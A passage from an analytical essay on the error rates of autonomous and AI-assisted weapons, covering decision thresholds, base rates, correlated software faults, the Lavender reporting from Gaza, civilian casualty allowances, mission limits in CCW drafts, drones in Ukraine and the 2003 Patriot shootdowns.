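The last standard comes from British workplace safety law. In a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must remove a risk unless the money, time and trouble required would be grossly disproportionate to it. An army under that rule would have to fit a second sensor that halved a weapon's errors for 2% of its price. The rule resembles the duty to take feasible precautions, but on its own it sets no upper limit on risk, so a weapon that was wrong a third of the time could pass if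 nobody knew how to improve it. British regulators therefore also set a level of risk above which they will not normally tolerate an activity. Another difficulty is that civilians in a war zone, unlike miners who can bargain, strike or vote, have no say in what the attacker considers disproportionate.

A sensible policy would probably combine several of these standards. It could require an army to show that its weapon does at least as well as the best available team, keep making practicable improvements, and stay under a cap. The comparison with the team prevents the army from using a worse method for convenience, and the cap still protects civilians if cheap weapons lead the army to fight more often. These standards depend on measuring error rates, which requires very large samples when errors are rare.

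### How sure an attacker should be

These standards judge a weapon over many engagements. A simple rule from decision theory deals with one target at a time. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, B the benefit of a right attack and H the harm of a wrongful one, both compared with holding fire. The expected benefit of attacking is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Attacking does more good than harm only if the benefit is larger, which gives:

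p > H / (H + B)

If a wrongful attack is 20 times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. A ratio of 5 gives 83% and a ratio of 100 gives 99%. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which corresponds to a ratio of 10 and a threshold of about 91%.

The benefit of attacking now, B, depends on what would happen if the attacker waited. If a suspected launcher is parked for the night and a drone could get a clearer view at dawn, attacking now gains little, so B is small and the threshold is high. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, B is large and the threshold is lower.

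Harm to bystanders also raises the threshold. If the attack will cause incidental harm C whether or not the target is lawful, the threshold becomes (H + C) / (H + B). With H at 20, B at 1 and C at 0.5, it rises from about 95% to nearly 98%. Once C is as large as B, the threshold reaches 100%, and even certainty about the target does not make the attack worthwhile. This test is stricter than legal proportionality, which forbids only excessive incidental harm.

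The supplier should not choose H and B, because it profits from a weapon that finds plenty of targets. A commander knows best what destroying a particular launcher would gain that day, but the value of a civilian's life should not vary from one officer to the next. The natural solution is for a government to set a minimum threshold in peacetime, preferably in public, after advice from lawyers and soldiers, and to let commanders raise it but not lower it. Commanders would lose some flexibility in an emergency, but that is also when they are most likely to overestimate B.

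Weighing lives in this way raises a serious moral objection. A patient who accepts a risky operation stands to gain from it, but a civilian whom an attacker might kill by mistake usually gains nothing. The formula adds up the attacker's benefit and the victim's loss as if they belonged to one person. It can also permit attacks that are morally unacceptable. If the target would be so valuable that B is four times H, the threshold falls to 20%, so the attacker could fire at someone who is probably a civilian. IHL forbids this because the duty not to aim at civilians has no exception for valuable suspects, and the proportionality rule, which does involve weighing, applies to bystanders.

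The formula therefore needs a minimum level of confidence that no benefit can lower. Some people will still refuse to put numbers on lives, but a weapon that fires above a set level of confidence already implies such a number, even if nobody has calculated it. If it fires at 80%, its owners are acting as though a wrongful killing were at most four times as bad as a right one is good. The formula is more useful for exposing such choices than for justifying an attack.

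### Why a 1% error rate can make one attack in six wrong

The probability in the rule depends on both the weapon's accuracy and how common lawful targets are where it operates, so a supplier's accuracy figure alone does not determine it.

Suppose a weapon searches an area containing 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are lawful targets. It detects 95% of the lawful targets and has a false positive rate of 1%. On average it attacks 47.5 lawful targets (95% of 50) and 9.5 unlawful ones (1% of the other 950), so one in six of its 57 attacks is wrong. When the weapon finds a match, the probability that the target is lawful is about 83%, well below the 95% detection rate.

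If 500 of the vehicles are lawful targets, the same weapon makes 475 right engagements and 5 wrong ones, so about 1% are wrong. A supplier who tested it on a range full of enemy vehicles could truthfully report that 99% of its engagements were right, and the buyer could then send it to a valley where one in six engagements would be wrong.

At a false positive rate of 1%, roughly 174 of the 1,000 vehicles would have to be lawful targets for a match to be 95% likely to be right. If only 50 were lawful targets, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.25%. The problem gets worse as the weapon destroys lawful targets. After one pass, an average of 2.5 of the 50 remain among about 940 other vehicles. If the weapon searches again, with a fresh chance of error for each vehicle, about four in five of its new engagements will be wrong.

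The army could demand a closer match before the weapon fires. If this lowered detection to 80% and the false positive rate to 0.2%, the weapon would make 40 right engagements and 1.9 wrongful ones, so just over 95% would be right. The army would miss 7.5 more lawful targets and avoid 7.6 wrongful engagements. If each wrongful engagement is 20 times as bad as a right one is good, the harm avoided would be about 20 times the benefit lost.

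The threshold should apply to the weakest match on which the weapon will fire, not to the average match. The closest matches may be almost certain to be lawful targets, while the chance for the weakest may be closer to 50%. A confidence score of 0.95 from the software means a 95% chance that the target is lawful only if 95% of targets with that score, in similar places, have turned out to be lawful.

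### One mistake in every weapon

Two forces can have the same average error rate and present very different dangers. Soldiers differ in eyesight, experience and nerves, so their mistakes vary to some extent. If one soldier mistakes a farmer's irrigation pipe for a rocket tube, the next may see that it is a pipe. Weapons that run the same software may all make that mistake, and keep making it until somebody notices.

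If a fleet of autonomous weapons has 100 encounters with civilians and a 1% chance of error in each, the expected number of wrongful engagements is one, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. If they all come from a single hidden fault that has a 1% chance of being present, there is a 1% chance that all 100 encounters go wrong. A cap on expected deaths would treat these two cases alike, so the people setting the limit should also ask how many could die before anyone could stop the fleet.

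Shared faults also make checking less effective. If two independent observers each wrongly approve a civilian as a target 1% of the time, both will do so only once in 10,000 cases. A second copy of the same software adds almost no protection, since it will usually repeat the first copy's mistake. An enemy who discovers the fault can also exploit it by parking farm machinery that triggers it beside an allied camp.

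People also copy one another's errors, as Ramos's snipers and machine-gun team may have done. Engineers can correct a software fault in every weapon at once, which nobody can do with soldiers' habits. That is an advantage for machines if someone is looking for the fault and can suspend the fleet quickly.

### Lavender

The best-known dispute over an accepted error rate concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. People formally approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, but they still had to decide how much error to accept.

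Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, reported the case for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its partner Local Call. The sources were six Israeli intelligence officers involved in using AI to generate targets. By their account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, including low-ranking ones. The army let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had picked someone. One source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person was male. The officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with a loose connection to militant groups or none. The army used another system, "Where's Daddy?", to track men to their family homes, and usually bombed them there at night.

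+972 also reported that the army would accept killing 15 to 20 civilians along with a low-ranking suspect, and more than 100 along with a senior commander. NAZA Documentary (2026), a website about a later film, repeats these figures.

If the 10% error rate applies to the people Lavender marked, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants, and a marked person was 90% likely to be a militant. Attacking on that basis alone makes sense only if a wrongful killing is at most nine times as bad as killing a militant is good. Checking the target's sex would catch few of the errors, since a man with no link to Hamas would pass, and quick approvals tend to fail for other reasons too.

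The Israeli military (IDF) denied most of this in a reply to the Guardian. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers could attack. It said analysts had to verify each target independently, and commanders assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike and did not attack when it was excessive. The IDF also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observed that the military did not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

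The fullest independent evidence came that December from the New York Times. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024) draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. It partly supports each side. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, one of them Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which fits the IDF's description. Six officers said some of the data was out of date, making it more likely that someone would mistake a civilian for a fighter.

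Checks varied between units. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing them talk about belonging to Hamas's military wing. According to three officers, being listed in Lavender was enough in other units. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The Times therefore corroborates the practice +972 described, at least in some units, but not the 10% or 20-second figures, which still rest on +972's anonymous sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully check the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. A written policy can also exist while some units habitually do something different, and that habit mattered more to people living in flagged houses.

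### Allowances for civilian deaths

The evidence on civilian casualty allowances is firmer, because the Times verified the military orders with officers who knew their content. Israeli protocols had four levels of risk, permitting no civilian deaths, up to 5, up to 10 or up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. The limit was sometimes 5 deaths and rarely 10. An order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October made 20 the standard limit and let mid-ranking officers apply it to strikes on even the lowest-ranking fighters. For a few Hamas leaders, senior commanders approved strikes they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians.

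Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, was targeted under both the old and new practices. In 2014 the military telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof before destroying his house, and everyone got out, including him. In October 2023 the military bombed without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

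A senior officer explained that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. In terms of the decision rule, it had raised B. Within weeks, from November 2023, it halved the number of civilian deaths it allowed when targeting low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat. The leadership may have had good military reasons for the change, but its speed is an argument for setting limits before a war, when fear and anger are less likely to affect the decision.

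With allowances this high, reducing bystander deaths can save more civilians than identifying targets correctly. If ten strikes each kill 20 bystanders, and one of the ten is aimed at a man who is not a militant, 201 civilians die. Perfect identification would prevent the mistaken strike and save 21 people. Reducing the bystander deaths from 20 to 5 in each strike would save 150, without any improvement in the software.

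The IDF's statement that it assessed every strike individually does not conflict with the order, because the allowance is a ceiling and an officer can still reject a strike that falls below it. The important question is whether officers considered a strike acceptable just because it fell below the ceiling. The National (2026) quotes a witness in *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, who says that 20 civilian deaths "became a benchmark". In *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), the film's directors describe interviewing 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional. The film does not independently confirm the 2024 report, because Abraham also wrote the report.

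Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, objects that Western armies routinely estimate civilian deaths before a strike to reduce them. An estimate can lead officers to change the weapon, warn residents or call off the attack. Zlochin adds that intelligence officers supply information and do not make the final decision. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that some of its witnesses had been involved in final authorisation. Estimating deaths is a safeguard, as Zlochin says, but it protects people only if a high estimate can stop the strike. Raising the limit to 20 deaths meant that fewer estimates were high enough to do so.

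On 8 October the military also ordered that all strikes together could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day. Officials described this cap as a precaution to limit strikes, while Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might see it as a quota to fill. The military dropped the cap two days after setting it, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

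The allowances for civilian deaths applied only to one strike at a time. A thousand strikes with an allowance of 20 permit 20,000 civilian deaths, even if every officer obeys the rules. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the military's report that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. Ben Daniel argues that once an army produces targets by the thousand, examining attacks individually reveals almost nothing about the overall result. His essay accuses Israel of genocide, which Israel denies, but the point about totals holds whether or not that charge is true. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that found Lavender in violation of international humanitarian law. Without access to the IDF's records, it is hard to know how far that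 finding applies to each unit that used the system.

An allowance also depends on the estimate officers compare with it. The Times found that they often used a crude model, which divided Gaza into 620 sectors and inferred how many residents remained in each from phone and Wi-Fi use. Officers then assumed that the people in a building had left at the same rate as their neighbours. But power cuts disconnected phones whose owners were still there, and the model did not account for families crowding together. One faulty assumption could lower the estimates for many buildings at once, and a fleet of weapons can share errors in the same way.

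Hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. In November 2023 the Israeli air force bombed a building to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's estimates were badly wrong. The Israeli military could have compared the estimates with the actual deaths, but according to 11 officers involved in choosing targets, it rarely tried to count the dead.

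## Limiting where, when and against what the weapon may act

Before activating an autonomous weapon, a commander can limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. These limits control how many opportunities the weapon has to misidentify a target. The commander can do little at that stage about the false positive rate, which depends on the software and on conditions over the target.

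### Counting the chances of a mistake

The expected number of false engagements is the number of non-targets the weapon encounters multiplied by its false positive rate. Suppose a drone searches 10 square kilometres for rocket launchers for two hours, and 30 civilian vehicles appear in each square kilometre every hour, so that it encounters 600 of them. If it mistakes one in every 1,000 for a launcher, the expected number of false engagements is 0.6. If engagements are not capped and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false engagement is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%.

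| Area searched | Time | Civilian vehicles met | Expected false engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 2 hours | 600 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 10 km² | 15 minutes | 75 | 0.075 | 7% |
| 1 km² | 2 hours | 60 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1 km² | 15 minutes | 7.5 | 0.0075 | 0.75% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, so the smallest search is 80 times safer than the largest only because the drone encounters fewer civilians.

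A commander can also use a limit on expected false engagements to set the search area and time. If the people who authorised the weapon accept 0.01 per mission, the drone may search one square kilometre for 20 minutes, or two for 10 minutes. The limit has to cover the whole operation, because a hundred drones that each search a separate square kilometre for 15 minutes raise the expected number back to 0.75, and the chance of at least one false engagement to 53%.

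The result is only as accurate as the estimates behind it, and traffic could be ten times heavier on market day. The commander also needs the error rate per vehicle, so a supplier's rate per camera image is not enough. A camera that checks its view ten times a second looks at a vehicle 300 times in half a minute. If an error rate of one in 1,000 applied independently to each look, the drone would have a 26% chance of attacking each civilian vehicle it watched for that long. The real figure would be lower because successive images look much alike.

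Tight limits can make a weapon less militarily effective. If the launcher could be anywhere in the 10 square kilometres, a drone confined to one of them has about a one in ten chance of looking in the right place. If scouts have already traced the launcher to a particular farm, the same limit barely reduces the drone's chance of finding it. An army with poor intelligence will therefore lose much more effectiveness under mission limits than an army that knows roughly where its targets are, and will be more tempted to loosen them.

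### The limits in the December 2025 draft

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's group of experts, states should limit a weapon's types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. They should also keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter, prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, and ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself. Several of these ideas were already in the experts' 2023 report, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

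A perimeter keeps the weapon out of places nobody has assessed. An officer who has watched one valley all morning knows something about the traffic there, but nothing about traffic in the next valley. But a launcher can escape by driving across the boundary, and an enemy who works out where the boundary is can park just beyond it.

A time limit reduces the risk that a target's status will change after launch, as when gunmen leave a house and a family returns. But the enemy may be able to wait until the time runs out, and the army must launch more weapons to cover a road all day.

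A cap on engagements keeps a hidden fault from causing repeated false engagements and lets someone review the first strike before allowing another. In the two-hour search, a cap of one removes the roughly 12% chance of two or more false engagements. It may also make a first mistake less likely, because the drone may use its only shot on a real target. If the drone would match three real launchers on average, in random order with the false matches, the chance that it spends its one shot on a civilian vehicle is about 16%. If the intelligence was wrong and there are no launchers in the area, that chance is still 45%, so the cap protects civilians least in that case.

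A cap on the number of strikes has a military disadvantage, since a second launcher may survive or a decoy may absorb the only shot. A munition that destroys itself on impact can strike only once anyway, so the cap matters mostly for guns, reusable drones and swarms. The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a partial precedent. As the ICRC notes, a weapon is exempt from that treaty's ban only if, among other conditions, it carries fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each can detect and engage a single target object.

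The rule against a weapon changing its own parameters keeps the calculation of expected false engagements valid. Suppose the software keeps learning in flight and, after an hour without finding a launcher, lowers the match it requires. If the false positive rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100 for the second hour of the two-hour search, the expected number of false engagements rises from 0.6 to 3.3 without the commander knowing. But if the weapon can't adapt, an enemy who covers the launchers with a new kind of netting may defeat it until engineers update it. The draft rules out only "significant" changes without human intervention, and people could disagree about which changes are significant, since even adjusting the camera for dusk could change the error rate.

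Deactivation lets people respond to news that arrives after launch, for instance that an aid convoy has entered the area. It requires a communications link, which the enemy can jam or use to find the operator. A self-destruct mechanism needs no link. A 1907 treaty on naval mines applied the same principle by requiring unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. However, a drone that blows itself up over a town may hurt people below, and if it only switches itself off, the enemy may recover its software intact.

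The draft's "and/or" would let a state fit a self-destruct timer and leave out the link. The ICRC's stricter proposal requires supervision and the ability to intervene as far as feasible, and accepts self-destruction or self-neutralisation instead only where supervision and intervention are not feasible. This seems better, because a timer cannot respond to the aid convoy. The ICRC also argues that no built-in feature excuses an attacker from taking other feasible precautions. If a different weapon would let a person stop the strike, the law may require the attacker to use it.

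### Attacking only objects that are military by nature

Under IHL, an object can be a military objective in four ways. A tank is one by nature. A hill may be one by its location, a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel by its use if troops are sleeping there. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature.

A target profile made from an object's shape, heat and engine noise cannot always separate a lawful target from an unlawful one. The clearest example in the ICRC working paper of August 2026 is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a military objective while the soldiers are using it, but it is protected again when it goes back to carrying only civilians. Its shape, heat and engine noise are the same in both cases.

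A tank's status is more stable, and a tank also looks less like anything civilian. The ICRC illustrates the second point with two examples. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

Better recognition won't stop a weapon from attacking civilian trucks of a model the enemy also uses. Suppose five of the 600 civilian vehicles in the earlier example are such trucks. Software that recognises the model perfectly, and that a supplier could describe as 100% accurate at recognising trucks, will attack all five if nothing stops it. That is far more than the 0.6 attacks on civilian vehicles expected from a weapon that sometimes mistakes a car for a launcher.

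The restriction has a military drawback, because autonomous weapons could not attack troops in pickups or on motorcycles, and armies would have another reason to move troops that way. Operators could still attack those vehicles with weapons for which they select each target. This is slower and requires more operators, but it gives a person a chance to notice whether the people in a pickup are soldiers.

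Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature does not guarantee that a strike will be lawful. A tank may be next to a full apartment block, its crew may be climbing out to surrender, or it may already be wrecked, so that destroying it gains nothing. The ICRC accepts that attacking even an object that is military by nature must offer a definite military advantage at the time.

Under the December draft, states should restrict these weapons to "military objects". The ICRC takes that phrase to mean objectives that are military by nature, but a reader could apply it to a hotel on nights when troops sleep there. The July 2026 draft omitted the restriction, and the ICRC asked states to restore it and word it clearly as a limit to objectives that are military by nature.

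### Missile defence at sea and weapons that seek radars

A warship's anti-missile gun needs few extra limits. The ICRC says such systems generally work in "controlled environments" against clearly defined military objects. Very few civilian objects fly at a ship at the speed of a missile, so even a mediocre false positive rate should produce few mistakes. The crew can switch off the automatic mode near a busy airport or when friendly aircraft are returning, which does little harm unless an attack comes at that moment.

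A munition that seeks radars, such as the Harpy, also has a narrow target type, but its user knows much less about where it will strike. Airports, weather stations and civilian ships have radars too, though the munition should ignore most of them if its library of hostile signals is accurate. The greater danger is probably that it will strike a hostile radar close to civilians. An air-defence radar on a truck may be parked in a field or beside a clinic, and the munition homes in on the signal without checking what is nearby.

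The area limit therefore has to prevent the incidental harm. If a mobile radar could be in any of ten places and one of them is next to the clinic, the commander should exclude that place or choose another weapon. Averaging the expected harm over all ten would not satisfy the ICRC, which requires every possible strike to be lawful. The ICRC does allow the proportionality test to count each radar's part in a wider attack when assessing the value of destroying it, if the radars belong to one air-defence network and the commander is attacking the whole network. Otherwise, each strike must be justified on its own.

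A short time limit reduces the weapon's usefulness less against radars than against launchers. Radar crews can switch off their radar until the munition has gone, but they can't use it to guide missiles at aircraft in the meantime.

### A drone over a town that has lost its link

The third setting is the hardest, partly because people use the same words for two different weapons. When jamming cuts the link, one drone continues towards the vehicle its operator has already chosen, while the other searches for something to attack. Only the second is an autonomous weapon, and the exposure calculation applies to everything it passes.

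Most of what is well established about Ukraine concerns drones that continue their missions after losing their signal. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at Russian air bases and said that some of its drones had used AI to follow a planned route to designated targets after losing their signal. A Norwegian report from June 2026, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, found that people in Ukraine still flew the drones manually, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. In August 2026, 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* reported that an analyst with Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems had said Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could complete a mission after Russian jamming had cut them off.

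The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is more recent and more limited. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation into the attack, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. In the wreckage of such drones, investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code listing what it had been trained to attack.

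According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to a petrol station, where its software was meant to pick out propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

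The evidence that the drone acted autonomously is fairly strong, but it comes mainly from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, covers the same deaths, so there are fewer independent investigations than headlines.

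If the account is right, this drone had a small target area and a narrow target type. These limits did not protect the victims, because a person had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions any military use of this one. The immediate failure was also in the drone's steering, which a false positive rate does not measure.

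Ukraine is testing AI in Russian-annexed Crimea that selects targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. As of late August 2026, nobody had reported deaths from those attacks. That month Al-Monitor cited experts as saying there had been no confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly. The Zaporizhzhia deaths are consistent with this, since the drone was looking for tanks of gas.

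An older case from Libya is often cited as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces fighting for the Tripoli government had used drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish Kargu-2, to pursue retreating fighters and convoys in 2020. The panel described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Its report does not show that a Kargu-2 was operating in that mode during any particular strike, that it selected a person, or that it killed anyone. The ICRC cites the report only as evidence of a general trend towards more autonomy and more offensive uses.

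### How the limits fail

Jamming can turn a weapon's rarely used fallback into its normal behaviour. On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and damaging four apartment buildings and the National Opera House. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said Ukraine was blocking both satellite navigation and radio control over the city. As a result, the Russian Shahed drones were relying on their own guidance and hitting essentially "anywhere". He said a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different procedure that day.

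UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* also relies on Beskrestnov, so this is still one official's explanation. A drone that has lost its way can also crash into a building, so scattered damage doesn't prove that software chose the buildings. But anyone who programs a drone to fly over a city full of jammers should expect it to be jammed. Under the ICRC's approach, the attacker must allow for such foreseeable changes before launch.

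If a drone loses its link to the operator, the safest fallback is to leave the area or disable itself where it will do little damage. Letting it finish an attack on a vehicle the operator chose seconds earlier may be reasonable if the vehicle is still in view and nobody else has come near. Letting it look for another target over a town is much harder to justify. Armies will resist a rule requiring the safest fallback because it wastes drones and gives the enemy more reason to jam them.

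Armies facing jamming have an alternative to autonomy at short range. Drones can trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the operator's commands without a radio signal to jam. Such drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable can snag and limits how far a drone can fly, so it won't help with an attack on a distant city. Nearer the front, though, it weakens the claim that jamming leaves an army no choice except autonomy.

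False navigation signals can defeat a perimeter in a way that is harder to notice. If they shift a drone's estimate of its position by three kilometres, it may search a different square kilometre while its records show it stayed inside the boundary. The drone could catch the error by comparing its camera's view with stored terrain images, as the Russian drones apparently did to stay on course. After a strike, the clearest sign of the error is photographs that don't match the recorded coordinates.

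Even if a weapon navigates correctly, it can endanger friendly troops when the front line moves. Suppose its search area begins two kilometres ahead of troops who are advancing at one kilometre an hour. They would reach the area after two hours, whereas a 15-minute mission would end while they were still 1.75 kilometres away. Civilians move too. If families flee down a road that was quiet at launch, traffic may rise from 30 vehicles an hour to 300, increasing the expected number of false engagements tenfold. Updated troop positions and traffic counts would reveal both problems, but only if someone compares them with the weapon's limits while they can still abort the mission.

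An outdated target list gives less warning, because the weapon may be working exactly as instructed. The enemy may have abandoned a listed depot, or an ally may have bought a listed model of radar. It would help to give each entry an expiry date, after which the weapon could not launch until somebody renewed the entry. Renewal has to include checking the target again, or it will only change the date. A unit that has lost contact with headquarters might then be unable to use its weapons during an attack, so commanders will want a way to override the expiry date, and they are most likely to use it when their information is oldest.

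## Giving a person a real say in the decision

Mission limits reduce the number of mistakes a weapon can make but can't catch individual mistakes, which a person examining a proposed attack sometimes can. Doing so takes human judgement, meaning the person's own assessment of whether the attack is lawful and right, made with enough information and time to reject it. An officer who could not have refused has not exercised this judgement, even if the attack required the officer's signature.

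### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software labels a truck on a road as a rocket launcher, gives the label a confidence score of 94% and proposes an attack. An officer who sees only the label and the score has no basis for disagreeing. The officer needs information that could show the software is wrong, such as a patrol's report or a list of the aid convoys due on that road. Some of this information should come from sources the software did not use, because an error in the software's data will otherwise mislead the officer too.

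The officer also needs time to look at the information, and more time when it is unclear. Training has to include cases where the system is wrong, because trainees who only see it succeed will learn that checking is a waste of effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train people to understand these systems' limits and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

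These measures help only if the officer has the authority to stop the attack. If refused proposals just go to a busier superior who approves them, the officer will soon stop refusing.

Officers must also be able to refuse without penalty. This is difficult to arrange because mistaken refusals are easier to see than mistaken approvals. Everybody knows when an officer spares a launcher that fires on a town that evening, but a farmer killed in an approved strike may be recorded as a fighter. Officers who want promotion will therefore tend to approve. An army can counter this by judging each decision on what the officer knew at the time, and by requiring commanders to overrule refusals in writing. Complete immunity would go too far, since it would also protect an officer who refused everything to avoid the work.

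### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires guided missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience working with the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an early 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates in lower and busier skies, where objects are easier to misidentify.

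The Army at first told units not to use the Patriot's automatic mode. It changed that guidance after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles led the Army to trust the system. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned about the likely consequences in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen.

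The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found faults in almost everything the battery's crew relied on. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed without its crew knowing, probably because of a power fault that gave no cockpit warning. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

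The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire. But the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. That is more worrying than if they had broken the rules, because another crew would probably have done the same.

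Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people a chance to review the decision. In April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

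Hawley writes that the director authorised a launch without realising it, because he either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him, which Hawley thought unwarranted. The formal safeguard depended on one person remembering what a routine order would do in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, also counted a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The board still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, clearly succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even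 a tiny error rate could lead to a shootdown. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

More control also made it harder to defend against missiles. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so Hawley believes the rule took the Patriot out of combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley still found the training too short and saw similar incidents in tests whenever events didn't go as planned.

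### USS Vincennes

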